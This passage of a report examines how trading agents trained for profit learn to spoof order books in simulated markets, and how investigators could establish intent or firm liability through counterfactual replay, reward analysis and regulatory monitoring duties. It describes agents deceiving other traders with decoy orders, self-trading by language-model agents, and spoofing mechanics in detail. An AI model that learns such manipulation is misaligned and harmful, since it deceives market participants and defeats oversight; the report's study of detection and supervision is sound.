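The steered agents' profits make it unclear whether they had stopped misleading other traders. They still made about 40 times as much as the honest program, and most of the traders who watched the book lost around $85,000 a day each, compared with about $1,700 when the honest program was trading. The recogniser used only the type of action and whether it was a buy or a sell, not the size or price of an order, and all its examples of spoofing came from Byrd's own designs. The steered agents may have found an honest strategy that he had not thought of, or a form of spoofing that was not among those examples. Byrd acknowledges that this method can prevent only behaviour that the recogniser detects.

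### Conditions estimated from Nasdaq data

In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas worked out mathematically when a market maker's most profitable strategy would include spoofing. They reasoned that an algorithm capable of finding the best strategy would learn to spoof under those conditions.

At each step, the inputs to the market maker in their model are its inventory and whether the orders at the best prices are mostly buys, mostly sells or balanced. It can place a small or large order at the best bid or ask, trade immediately or do nothing. Its reward is the change in its wealth minus a penalty that grows with the square of its inventory, so the penalty for holding two units is four times the penalty for holding one.

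The researchers used Nasdaq data from April 2023 to estimate how the state of the order book affects an order's chance of filling. These are their figures for Apple shares over one second.

| State of the book | Chance that a sell order fills | Chance that a buy order fills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly sell orders | 10.5% | 22.0% |
| Balanced | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Mostly buy orders | 19.1% | 11.8% |

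When the book is mostly sell orders, a market maker with one unit to sell has a 10.5% chance of selling it in the next second. If it first enters a large buy order, then under the model's assumptions the book fills with buy orders by the next step, and the chance rises to 19.1%. The market maker loses a second and runs a 22% risk that its large order will buy something. Spoofing is worthwhile if the better chance of selling outweighs the delay and that risk.

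The proof needs two main conditions. When the book shows mostly buy orders, a sell order must be more likely to fill than a buy order, and when it shows mostly sell orders, the reverse must be true. Cartea and colleagues found that both conditions held for all six shares they tested, over intervals of half a second, one second and five seconds. For each share, the best strategy therefore included spoofing at some level of aversion to holding inventory.

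They say they did not give the algorithm a spoofing action, because a large order becomes spoofing only when an order on the other side follows it. However, every large order in the model disappears before the next step, so the algorithm did not have to learn to cancel. Also, no more than one unit of a large order can fill in the model, while a real spoofer might have to buy or sell the whole amount.

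Sometimes the market maker even wanted its large order to fill, because it expected to resell quickly in the order book it had just skewed. In one illustration with Amazon shares, the large order was worthwhile only in this case. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, therefore use "spoofing" only when the market maker wants to avoid a fill, and treat the other case as a separate kind of manipulation. The distinction matters because the US ban on spoofing requires an intent to cancel.

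The researchers also simulated two market makers trading Cisco shares at one-second intervals. Trading alone for 50 steps, one spoofed about 33 times and the other 14. When the two traded in the same market after separate training, each spoofed about 37 times, because each could exploit order book imbalances that the other had created. When they kept learning in that market, the counts were about 20 and 36. Related research has found that pricing algorithms can learn to collude without any agreement or intent.

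### Liquidity and benchmark manipulation

In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) investigated what kind of market is easiest to spoof. They programmed the spoofer to enter a buy order for 200 units just below the best bid, and used reinforcement learning only to set the price of its one-unit sell order. The reward was the change in the value of the spoofer's cash and holdings.

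Twelve of the simulation's 24 ordinary traders learned from the order book. They treated an unfilled buy order as a sign that low bids were failing, so the 200-unit order led them to bid higher. When a market maker quoted many buy and sell prices close to the asset's value, its sell orders undercut the spoofer and gave the traders evidence that a low bid could succeed. The spoofer made a profit in all nine versions of the market, but much less in the most liquid ones. The best selling price the researchers found was 140 ticks above the estimated value in the least liquid market and only 10 in the most liquid.

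Gu and colleagues also describe work by Shearer and colleagues on benchmark manipulation, which means distorting a published rate or index that other contracts use as a reference. In an extended version of the same kind of simulation, agents whose only goal was profit found manipulative strategies. This experiment resembles Byrd's more than Gu's, because the researchers did not supply the manipulative strategies.

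| Study | What the designers supplied | What remained for the agent to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | Manipulative actions and their effect | When to use them |
| Byrd | Ordinary orders, cancellation and ten traders who followed the book | The whole sequence |
| Cartea and colleagues | Large orders that always expired after one step | When to use one and trade on the other side |
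| Gu and colleagues | The complete misleading order | The price of the genuine order |
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | An exploitable price formula and a forced final sale | How to trade before that sale |

### When an agent does not learn to spoof

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for supervising AI in finance, says these experiments show that spoofing by agents "arises often". But the experimenters designed their markets to study manipulation, and an agent's success in one doesn't tell us how common the conditions for spoofing are in other markets. Agents must be able to place and cancel orders to spoof, but that ability alone isn't enough for spoofing to arise.

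Other traders must also react to the book. In the example of the ten-lot bid, if everyone ignored the large order, the small bid would still fill one time in five. The large order would then add only fees and risk, and the agent would learn to avoid it.

Spoofing can be unprofitable even when other traders react, because the large order may fill. If someone buys all 500 lots and the agent loses one cent a lot reversing the trade, it loses 500 cents, compared with a gain of 10 cents from a successful attempt. Even if the small bid always filled, spoofing would be better than quiet waiting only if the large order filled completely in fewer than 1.6% of attempts. Coscia's large orders filled far less often than that.

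Updating orders faster helps a spoofer keep its large order from being filled. Gu and colleagues compared a spoofer that could update its orders about every 50 steps with one that could do so only about every 167. The faster spoofer had less of its large order filled and made 13% to 35% more profit, depending on the market.

In the model by Cartea and colleagues, a market maker with a strong enough dislike of inventory does not spoof, because an accidental fill is too costly. A market maker also does not spoof when the spread is close to zero, since it can trade immediately at almost no cost. The large order must also tilt the book fairly reliably. For most of the shares they tested, the proof still worked if the order failed to tilt the book 20% to 50% of the time. For Cisco and Intel, it worked only if the order failed no more than 4% to 20% of the time.

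Finally, the agent needs enough practice to learn that manipulation is profitable. It has to try the right combination of actions by chance, and random price movements can hide a small profit. This is less of an obstacle for spoofing than for the slow pump and dump, because an attempt can finish in under a second and the agent can repeat it thousands of times.

### Are simulated traders too easily fooled?

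With 2,500-share orders in Byrd's market, nine of the ten traders who watched the order book lost an average of about $757,000 a day each, yet never changed their method. A real firm would have switched off such a program quickly. Multiplying the average results by the number of traders shows that the agent collected less than 1% of the ten traders' losses, and nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 traders who ignored the book.

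Byrd's profit figures are therefore not a realistic estimate of what a learned spoofer could earn, since real traders would adapt. However, in the simulations by Wang, Hoang and colleagues described earlier, adaptation reduced the opportunity for spoofing without eliminating it.

Real prices respond to the balance of buy and sell orders, but more strongly for some shares than others. Nandi and colleagues analysed five shares on one day in June 2012. For Microsoft, a change from a balanced book to one with only buy orders was associated with a price rise of about 0.48 of a half-spread within a second. The figure was 0.35 for Intel, but at most about 0.03 for Apple, Amazon and Google, whose spreads were several price steps wide.

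They also tested ABIDES, the simulator Byrd had used, with a different mix of traders. A large order that shifted the imbalance by 0.5 moved the price by 0.09 of a half-spread after one second, compared with the 0.24 predicted from the Microsoft data. Over that interval, at least, the simulated traders reacted less than the real market seemed to.

However, historical data can exaggerate how well a false order would work. Most large bids come from people who want to buy, and they may go on to buy at higher prices whether or not anyone reacts to the bid. Data about honest orders therefore cannot show how much of the later price movement a spoofer could cause with a false one. The same problem affects the fill rates that Cartea and colleagues used.

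The best answer to the objection is that Coscia and Sarao made their money by misleading real traders and their programs, so an agent in a similar market would have a profitable scheme to discover. It is less certain that the agent would find the scheme by exploring, since both men already knew what they were looking for.

Developers often train agents in simulated markets before letting them trade with real money. If the simulated traders are unrealistically easy to fool, an agent may learn to spoof and continue in the real market, even if it would never have learned to spoof by trading against real traders.

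### Whether there has been a real case

None of the US and UK cases in the earlier sections concerned spoofing by a learned agent. The experiments in this section used simulations and market data, and none involved a real agent that an authority had accused of learning to spoof.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that learned agents do not manipulate markets. Authorities do not publicise every investigation, and when they settle a case, they may disclose that an algorithm placed the orders without explaining how it was developed. A regulator that saw only the order flow could not easily tell a learned policy from a written rule.

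## Which evidence works against a learned agent

If nobody wrote the rule behind a suspicious pattern of orders, much of the kind of evidence that convicted Coscia is missing. There are no cancellation rules to read, and no programmer can testify that the trader asked for a decoy. It seemed impossible to Byrd that a human trader could spoof by accident, but entirely plausible that a developer's agent would discover spoofing on its own. He added that this might not violate the US ban, since the CFTC does not count reckless trading as spoofing.

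An investigator therefore has to prove separately what the large orders did for the agent and what some person wanted or knew. In Coscia's case, the same few rules were evidence of both.

### Order flow with nobody to question

The measures that the FCA used against the Mizuho traders work just as well on a learned agent, but the final inference from conduct to intent is missing. The tribunal inferred that the three men had not wanted their large orders to trade, partly because their conduct did not fit the strategies they described. The owner of a learned agent may have no strategy to describe. If she says she doesn't know why it keeps cancelling its large orders, nothing in the order flow contradicts her. Nandi and colleagues state that the patterns their surveillance software looks for are not estimates of intent.

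Investigators can examine a learned agent in ways they cannot examine a trader. In *R v Moloney*, an English murder case, the trial judge told the jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see what he had intended. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) quotes the remark and points out that people can look inside an algorithm.

### Looking inside the policy

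Investigators can measure which inputs influence an agent's actions even when the agent is a neural network. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) does this with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. The paper used it to check that simulated traders trained towards different objectives relied on the signals those objectives implied.

Suppose an agent's probability of cancelling its large order is 10% on average but 90% at one moment. SHAP would divide the 80-percentage-point difference among the inputs. If 65 points come from the small order having just filled, and only five from a price move in a related contract, the agent is behaving more like Coscia's program than like a market maker.

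Attribution figures are less exact than they look. A price move often causes an order to fill, so these two inputs change together, and the method may attribute the influence of one to the other. Even an accurate attribution shows only what influences the agent, and its developers may never have known about that influence.

People choose a learned agent's inputs and possible actions, and an investigator can ask about those choices. One input to Byrd's agent was whether the market had moved since the agent placed an order that was still unfilled, and that information has honest uses. A developer would find it harder to explain giving an agent an action that moves its order to the back of the queue, which Sarao's program did automatically.

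### Rewards, training markets and test results

The developers also wrote the reward, which is the nearest thing a learned agent has to a specification. *Operational Agency* (2026), a proposal for tracing blame through AI systems, argues that a reward function can be direct evidence of specific intent if someone built it for a wrongful end. Its example is a reward designed to get round copyright protection. In trading, an investigator might find one of these:

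```
Reward A  =  profit − fees

Reward B  =  profit − fees
             + bonus × (shift in the imbalance that helps the small order)
             − penalty × (lots filled in large orders)
```

Most people would expect a trading firm to choose Reward A. Tsaknaki and colleagues note that agents optimise their rewards without awareness of regulation, so this choice proves only that the developers wanted profit. Reward B also rewards the agent for tilting the order book and penalises it when its large orders trade. A firm would struggle to give an honest reason for both extra terms.

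Many rewards will fall between the two. A penalty on all holdings, as in the market-making model by Cartea and colleagues, is ordinary risk control, even though it discourages fills. A penalty that applies only when large orders fill has the same asymmetry as Coscia's partial-fill rule.

The training market is weaker evidence, because a realistic one has to include traders who react to the order book. It becomes more useful if the developers compared several markets. For example, if they trained one copy of the agent with such traders and another without them, and only the first made money, they knew that the profit depended on other traders' reactions, though not necessarily that it came from misleading orders.

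Test results can be more direct evidence of a person's state of mind. For example, a March report might show that the agent entered 900 large orders, of which two traded. An engineer asks why, and a manager replies that the agent is profitable and should go live. The manager now knows about a pattern that needs explaining, even though he did not design a decoy. Telling the engineer to stop counting fills might look even worse. Ashton explains that courts sometimes treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it, and argues that a general definition of intent for algorithms would make it harder for an owner to plead ignorance. But Ashton also accepts that intent in an algorithm might not establish intent in its owner.

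The same records can help an honest firm. If they show that a developer noticed the cancellations, penalised them and retrained the agent, they are good evidence that the developer did not want it to spoof, even if the new version found another way to mislead.

### Definitions of intent that apply to programs

If an expert witness said that an agent "meant" to mislead other traders, a court would need to know what that claim means. Several researchers have defined intention in terms of the outcomes that give an agent its reason to act, without requiring the agent to be conscious.

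Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. They assume that the agent has beliefs about what its actions will cause and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent.

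Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, built on this definition. In theirs, an agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes O in a situation e if it meets three conditions:

1. There is a set of outcomes Y that includes O. Each outcome in Y has its own set of situations in which the analyst holds it fixed, and e belongs to the sets for O.
2. The agent could have followed another policy, π′, such that

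```
expected utility of π  ≤  expected utility of π′, with each outcome in Y
                          fixed, in its own set of situations,
                          at the value it would have had under π
```

3. No smaller choice of Y, or of the sets of situations, satisfies condition 2.

Condition 2 means that the alternative would be at least as good for the agent if the outcomes in Y were guaranteed anyway. Condition 3 excludes side effects. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

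### Applying the definition to a spoof order

Take the agent from the previous section, which earns a reward of 10 if its small bid fills at 100.00 and nothing otherwise. If it waits, the bid fills one time in five. Suppose that a large sell order raises this to four times in five, but costs an average of 0.5 in fees and accidental fills. Treating the reward as the agent's utility gives these figures:

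```
Enter the large order:                       0.8 × 10 − 0.5  =  7.5
Wait:                                        0.2 × 10        =  2
Wait, while other traders react as if
the large order were in the book:            0.8 × 10        =  8
```

Waiting is normally much worse for the agent than entering the large order. It becomes the better choice if the other traders would react the same way without the order, so under the definition the agent intends to cause that reaction. Holding fixed what happens to the large order itself does not make waiting any better, so the agent does not intend to sell the 500 lots. The definition gives the opposite result for a firm that really had 500 lots to sell, because a guaranteed sale would remove its reason for placing the order. It therefore distinguishes Mr Justice Baker's two sellers, even though their offers looked identical.

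It also excludes luck, so in the one case in five where the small bid would have filled anyway, the agent did not intentionally cause the fill. Ward and colleagues criticise Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition on this point because it can count an agent as intending a very good outcome that the agent had no power to bring about.

The US ban requires an intent to cancel, which is an intent about a later act and so what Ashton calls ulterior intent. An agent has ulterior intent if it can foresee a situation in which it would intentionally produce the result, and is already committed to doing so if that situation arises. A program with a fixed policy arguably has that commitment from the day its owner switches it on, but an agent that is still learning has no such fixed commitment. Investigators could test a fixed policy by simulating many possible continuations from the moment it placed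 a large order and counting how often it leaves the order to trade when a buyer arrives.

For direct intent, Ashton requires that the agent had an alternative, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause that result, and aimed at it. Foresight is harder to establish for a Q-learning agent, which stores estimates of future reward but does not forecast what other traders will do. Ashton thinks such agents plan implicitly, because the estimates carry information about later situations. A defence lawyer could answer that an estimated reward of 7.5 for entering an order is not a belief that anyone will be misled.

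### Objections to the definitions

The calculation treats the agent as maximising a utility, but a trained policy may be a collection of habits that happened to earn reward. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end. On their test, the agent had not intended to get the coin, although collecting it was the goal of the game. A spoofing agent might likewise keep entering large orders even when other traders' reaction was already guaranteed, because it had never met that situation in training. The test would then find no intent to make other traders react, even though the orders made money only because those traders reacted.

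The answer also depends on which alternatives the analyst allows. If the only alternative is to buy immediately at 100.01, which earns nothing whether or not other traders react, condition 2 fails, so the agent no longer counts as intending the reaction. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about which alternatives to compare.

They accept the same about the choice of variables. In one of their examples, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will hit a man whose body will stop it. Whoever diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the man's death if the model has a separate variable for each, and intends both if one variable covers them.

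A defence expert could model a spoof order the same way, with one variable for other programs' reactions and another for the false impression of supply. The expert could then conclude that the agent intended only the reactions. The prosecution could reply with Ashton's rule that a necessary step towards an intended result is itself intended. That reply works if the programs reacted because the order misled them.

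Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), objects that these definitions excuse too much because they treat every side effect as unintended. Criminal law can treat a near-certain side effect as intended, such as the deaths of passengers when someone bombs a plane for the insurance money. But extending this approach to the spoofing ban would be risky. A market maker knows it will cancel nearly all its orders, so a test based on near-certainty could make honest traders guilty.

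*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes scoring a whole system instead of a single act. Evaluators would give the system up to four points each for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and take the average. Chiappetta and Mahari have not validated the test and warn that systems could game it. Even an accurate score would be little use in a spoofing case, since a simple policy could place thousands of misleading orders and still score low on foresight. Chiappetta and Mahari intend the score as a guide to how much oversight a system needs, and say that liability must attach to people.

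### Counterfactual replay

Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that does not require knowing the agent's utility. The analyst fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. The two versions give the same answer if the agent always finds the best policy and departs from its usual one only when it gains from the change. Real agents are not that reliable, but the test is practical. Counterfactual replay applies the same idea to recorded trading by rerunning the program on the same market situation with one feature changed.

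Suppose an investigator obtains the exact version of a policy that was trading on the days in question. She uses a rule fixed in advance to select 1,000 recorded situations in which the agent had a small buy order waiting. She runs the policy on each situation unchanged, then with the small order removed, then with the order book hidden from other traders. The agent had trained in markets with visible and hidden books, and one of its inputs indicates which kind it is in.

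| Version of the situation | Large sell orders in 1,000 runs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 420 | 42% |
| Small buy order removed | 30 | 3% |
| Other traders cannot see the book | 40 | 4% |

The agent nearly stops placing large orders when the book is hidden and nobody can see them, and also when it has no small order for them to help. An agent that wanted to sell 500 lots would usually still have a reason to place the large order in the hidden book, because it could still trade there. The natural conclusion is that the large order serves to move other traders so that the small one fills.

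Either change alone would be less convincing. A market maker that quotes both sides together might withdraw its offer when it has no bid, and an honest seller might display a large order to attract a buyer. The investigator can test the second explanation with another run in which a buyer starts to fill the large order, because an agent trying to attract buyers should let it trade. The investigator should also change something irrelevant, such as another trader's small order far from the best prices. If that cuts the rate as well, the agent may be reacting to unfamiliar situations.

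These numbers don't show that any person intended the scheme, because they would be the same whether the developers had asked for a decoy or only for profit. If the firm ran the replay itself, though, the results would be good evidence of what the firm knew from then on.

The choice of situations matters too. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare an agent's chance of causing an event with the highest and lowest chances that any reasonable policy would give:

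```
score  =  (agent's chance − lowest chance) / (highest chance − lowest chance)
```

The researchers tested their method on a simulated car that hit a pedestrian. The car scored 0.73, but on average its choices could change the chance of a collision by only 0.18, too little to support a conclusion. The researchers then varied the slipperiness of the road, the pedestrian's caution and the driver's view. Over 21 scenarios the score averaged 0.84 and the car's influence reached 0.50, which met their thresholds for evidence of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) presents the same method as a way to analyse an agent's behaviour after the event. In a spoofing case, the method would be a reason to concentrate on moments when the small order was unlikely to fill without help.

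Cano Córdoba and colleagues say their method provides only "incomplete evidence" of intention, because it needs an accurate model of the environment and cannot reveal what the agent believes.

### How a replay can mislead

A policy can respond only to its inputs. If the agent in the example had no input for whether the book was visible, hiding the book would not change its first decision. It would still place the large order 42% of the time, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that visibility was irrelevant. She could train new copies of the agent in a market where nobody reacts to the book, but that would show what the training rewards, which may differ from what this policy learned.

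Nandi and colleagues ran their Claude agents on the same market paths with and without a price response to the book. The simulator generates its random events before trading starts, so both versions begin from identical conditions. Neither model's alerts or fills changed detectably when it acted as a market maker. This is consistent with agents that were not exploiting the response, but with only 12 decisions per session, they may have had too little information to detect it.

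Replaying a single decision requires only the recorded inputs, but following the agent for several seconds requires a simulator, and the result may depend on how the other simulated traders react. Nandi and colleagues' default rule, which they did not estimate from market data, shifts the other traders' quotes by two ticks once the imbalance passes 0.4 in either direction. An alternative rule shifts the quotes by one tick, with a probability equal to the size of the imbalance. The 500-lot order in this report's opening example takes the imbalance to −0.67, so it would always move the quotes two ticks under the first rule, but only two-thirds of a tick on average under the second. An investigator should repeat the replay under several plausible rules.

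The firm may also have retrained the agent since the trading took place. A version trained after the regulator's first letter may show no manipulative behavior even if the earlier one did. The investigator needs the policy's saved parameters from the day of the trading, the inputs it received and any memory it carried over from earlier orders.

Some agents choose actions at random part of the time, especially while they are still learning. If an agent with six possible actions chose one at random in 20% of situations, it would place a large order by chance about 3.3% of the time, whatever it had learned. That could account for the 3% and 4% in the table, but not the 42%. This random exploration could also explain a single large order. Ashton doubts that an agent exploring in this way intends the results of its actions.

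Like repeated cancellations, the 1,000 situations may not be independent, because many may come from the same episode. Nandi and colleagues accounted for this by calculating their margins of error from whole market paths rather than individual sessions.

### Prompts and written reasoning

A language-model agent's prompt, its written instructions, is as good evidence as a specification if it describes the scheme, but a prompt such as "Maximise profit" is as uninformative as Reward A. The investigator should collect every instruction the model received, because the developer, the broker and the customer may each have written part of the prompt.

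Changes to a prompt can help show intent. When Nandi and colleagues added one sentence about proper conduct to the prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded with itself in two of 30 sessions, down from ten of 30, without any controls on its orders. If a firm had used such a sentence and then deleted it because profits fell, the deletion would be a human decision with a date and a known effect.

The model may also write down its reasons. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, built a simulated market in which language-model agents had to update a file of plans and a file of insights before forecasting prices and placing orders. The written reasons were generally consistent with the forecasts and trades. During price bubbles, agents wrote about chasing momentum and riding the bubble. The bubbles shrank when prompts discouraged this behaviour and grew when prompts encouraged it.

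A spoofing agent's log might similarly contain a plan to "add visible supply until the bid fills". An investigator could use that plan to decide what to test, and if staff had read it, it would be strong evidence of what they knew, but it would not be a confession by anyone. A model's stated reasoning can also be incomplete, and there may be none to read, as in Nandi and colleagues' November 2026 study, which ran the models with their thinking switched off.

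Replaying a decision with a changed prompt can check an agent's stated reason, but the change may affect more than the investigator intends. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Applied mechanically, their test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. They suggest instead that the extra sentence, which named the explosive, may have made the model recognise the text or give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, telling a trading agent that nobody can see its orders might draw its attention to manipulation. Changing the market data and keeping the wording the same would be safer.

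An investigator can use saved replies to reproduce exactly what a language-model agent did, but testing what it would do in a changed situation requires new replies from the same model. If the provider has withdrawn that version, only the original record remains. Replies can also vary between runs, so the investigator should test each situation many times.

The table compares what each type of evidence can prove for the two kinds of program.

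| Type of evidence | Rule-based program | Learned agent | Substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order flow | Shows the pattern and supports an inference about whoever chose the rules | Shows the pattern and its effect, but not a person's purpose | Counterfactual replay for the order's function; staff records for a person's knowledge |
| Source code | Shows when the program will cancel | May contain no cancellation rule | Measures of which inputs matter; running the saved policy forward |
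| Specification | Describes the behaviour the trader wanted | May ask only for profit | The reward, the inputs and the list of actions |
| Programmer's testimony | Can report a request for a decoy | The developer may not have known what the agent would learn | Testimony about training choices and why the firm released this version |
| Test results | Show whether large orders filled and how the trader responded | Often the best evidence of what staff knew | If missing, new tests on the saved policy, which cannot show what staff knew earlier |
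| Messages | May state the purpose before the first trade | More likely to show that staff discovered the behaviour later | Warnings, approvals and decisions to leave the agent running |
| Prompts | Usually none | For language-model agents, show what people asked for | Earlier versions of the prompt and the reasons for changing it |
| Written reasoning | Usually none | Suggests what to test, but may be incomplete | Replay with changed market data; evidence of who read the log |

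## Liability when purpose cannot be proved

A counterfactual replay may show that a trading agent's large orders served to mislead other traders, even though no message, reward or witness shows that any person wanted this. In that case, US charges of spoofing and fraud fail. An authority can still try to prove that the firm was reckless, or that it neglected its duties to test and supervise the agent. Several legal scholars doubt that charges of recklessness or neglect are enough, so they want new rules as well.

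An invented case helps to compare the options. A firm with offices in London and Chicago trains an agent to maximise profit after fees, and lets it trade futures and shares. In tests the agent made money and stayed within its risk limits, but nobody counted how often its large orders filled. It spoofs from its first day in the market. The firm's surveillance software flags large orders that the agent cancels when its small orders on the other side fill, and sends four alerts a day to a compliance inbox. The analyst who used to read them has changed jobs, and nobody opens the inbox. After three weeks, or 15 trading days, it holds 60 unread alerts. An exchange then asks about the orders, and the firm switches off the agent, which has made £200,000.

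### When leaving the agent on becomes a choice

In the US, CFTC Rule 180.1 and SEC Rule 10b-5 both reach reckless deception, which takes an extreme departure from ordinary care.

The launch alone probably does not meet that standard. Byrd's 2022 experiment had already shown that an agent trained for profit can learn to spoof, so a careful firm would have counted how many of its agent's orders were filled. But omitting that one check looks more like carelessness than an extreme departure, particularly if other firms omit it too, though each public warning weakens that excuse.

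The unread alerts are better evidence, but why nobody read them matters more than how many there were. Surveillance software raises many false alarms, and 60 alerts from one detection rule about one agent may be the same false alarm repeated. If a fault sent the alerts to an address no longer in use, the firm was probably only negligent. If the head of compliance knew that nobody had read the inbox since the analyst left, and let the agent keep running, a court could well call that reckless.

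Someone might also have muted the alerts because they kept flagging the firm's most profitable agent. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that people are wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Wilful blindness counts as knowledge, a more serious finding than recklessness.

The charge changes if a supervisor actually knows what the agent is doing. Suppose that on the eighth day the head of trading opens an alert and sees 40 large sell orders, each cancelled just after a small buy order filled. An engineer tells him that the small orders hardly ever fill without the large ones. If he leaves the agent on, a prosecutor can argue that he has adopted its method, as with the customer who read her agent's order log. The argument depends on how much he learned from the alert. The head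 of a high-frequency desk would learn almost nothing from an alert that read only "High cancellation rate".

He may fairly say that he needed time to investigate, but stopping an agent takes seconds, and the firm can investigate while it is off. The firm would lose the profit the agent would have made, or face some disruption if it has promised an exchange to keep quoting prices. He could easily defend waiting an hour to stop the agent while somebody reads the order records, but it would be hard to defend letting it trade for another week "pending review".

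| What has happened | What somebody at the firm knows | Most promising charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent starts trading after thin tests | It makes money | Failure to test properly |
| A fault hides the alerts | Nothing about the orders | Failure to monitor |
| The head of compliance learns that nobody reads the alerts | Nobody would notice manipulation | Recklessness (US) |
| Someone mutes the alerts to avoid learning more | Manipulation is likely | Recklessness, or knowledge through wilful blindness (US) |
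| The head of trading understands the pattern and leaves the agent on | What the large orders do | Spoofing, for the later orders |

Recklessness is less useful in the UK, where the criminal offence in section 90 requires an intention to create the misleading impression, and nobody here had that intention. It is unsettled whether the civil test covers an owner who, like that customer, had no intention either way.

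The FCA can also penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a regulatory requirement in the area the manager ran and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The FCA has to prove that the manager did not take those steps. An inbox that nobody had opened for three weeks would help prove this.

### Duties to test, monitor and stop

The simplest case against the firm may be that it lacked working controls. Firms that trade by algorithm must have them, and a firm without them has broken the rules even if its agent did not manipulate the market.

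The main EU rules are in Regulatory Technical Standard 6 (RTS 6), which has applied since 2018 and the UK kept after leaving the EU. Before launch, a firm must test that an algorithm behaves as intended and does not contribute to disorderly trading. Someone chosen by senior management must approve the launch. Afterwards, the firm must monitor its trading in real time, run an automated search for signs of manipulation and have procedures for following up alerts. It also needs a kill switch that can immediately cancel every unfilled order.

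The first of these duties is awkward to apply to a learned agent, because if the firm asked only for profit, it is hard to call any profitable behaviour unintended. The firm therefore needs to write down what the agent must not do, such as placing large orders and withdrawing them when someone starts to fill them, and test the agent for these behaviours.

Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for their AI models. They also reviewed 15 published designs for language-model trading agents, and none described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. A firm using such a design would have to add a separate kill switch.

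Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation adds a duty to detect suspicious orders and report them to the regulator without delay. The invented firm's software detected them, but nobody opened the alerts, so the firm reported nothing. The FCA did not have to show that anyone had manipulated a market when it fined Citigroup Global Markets £12.6 million in August 2022 for breaking this duty. After the regulation took effect in 2016, the bank had taken 18 months to identify and assess the abuse risks it needed to detect.

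The closest American precedent for the unread alerts is the SEC's case against Knight Capital, which involved no manipulation. Knight was the first firm penalised under the SEC's market-access rule, which requires brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to keep controls that limit their financial risk and ensure they comply with regulations. In late July 2012, Knight began installing new software on its order-routing servers but missed one of them. On 1 August, orders meant for the new software set off an old function on that server. In 45 minutes the router carried out more than four million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

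Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router. The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Although nobody suggested that Knight had intended what happened, it paid a $12 million penalty in 2013 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The market-access rule does not cover futures. In futures markets, the CFTC requires the firms it registers to supervise their business diligently, and exchanges have their own rules. CME Group's rule on disruptive practices bans orders placed with intent to cancel, but it also bans messages sent with reckless disregard for their adverse impact on orderly trading or fair execution. The second ban fits the invented case better. According to CME Group, an accidental order does not break the disruptive-practices rule, though it may break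 others.

These duties have two weaknesses as a response to spoofing. First, many of the required controls are meant to stop malfunctioning programs, such as Knight's. A 500-lot offer one cent above the market would pass limits on order size and price, because nothing is wrong with the order on its own. Second, a finding of poor controls, unlike a finding of manipulation, does not establish that the market was deceived, and a large firm may regard the fine as a cost of doing business.

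### What regulators and the industry have found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade their own money complied with RTS 6. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, but surveillance was more uneven. At some firms, a few employees handled a large volume of alerts, and firms without formal procedures often took longer to investigate them. The inbox in the invented case is an extreme version of a problem the FCA found.

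The FCA found that some firms concentrated on whether an algorithm worked when they tested it, and considered misconduct more thoroughly only in surveillance after trading. This gap matters more for learned agents than for rule-based programs, because whoever wrote a program's rules at least knows what they are, while testing may be the first chance anyone has to see what a learned agent does. The FCA also found compliance staff who did not know enough about algorithms to challenge them, and users of other companies' algorithms who did not understand well how these had been developed.

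The review does not name any firms and mostly refers to "some" or "many" of them, so it does not show how common each failing is. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA asked two of the ten firms for attestations (formal confirmations of progress).

The Financial Markets Standards Board, a private body whose members include large banks and investors, has acknowledged this specific risk. Its paper *AI in Trading* (2026) includes a case study of bond dealers whose market-making agents keep learning from their own trades. The paper says that such an agent may discover that placing and quickly cancelling large orders on the other side of the book affects its chance of a fill. It recommends independent controls that look for prohibited patterns, and two named people for each agent, one who owns the code and one responsible for its use.

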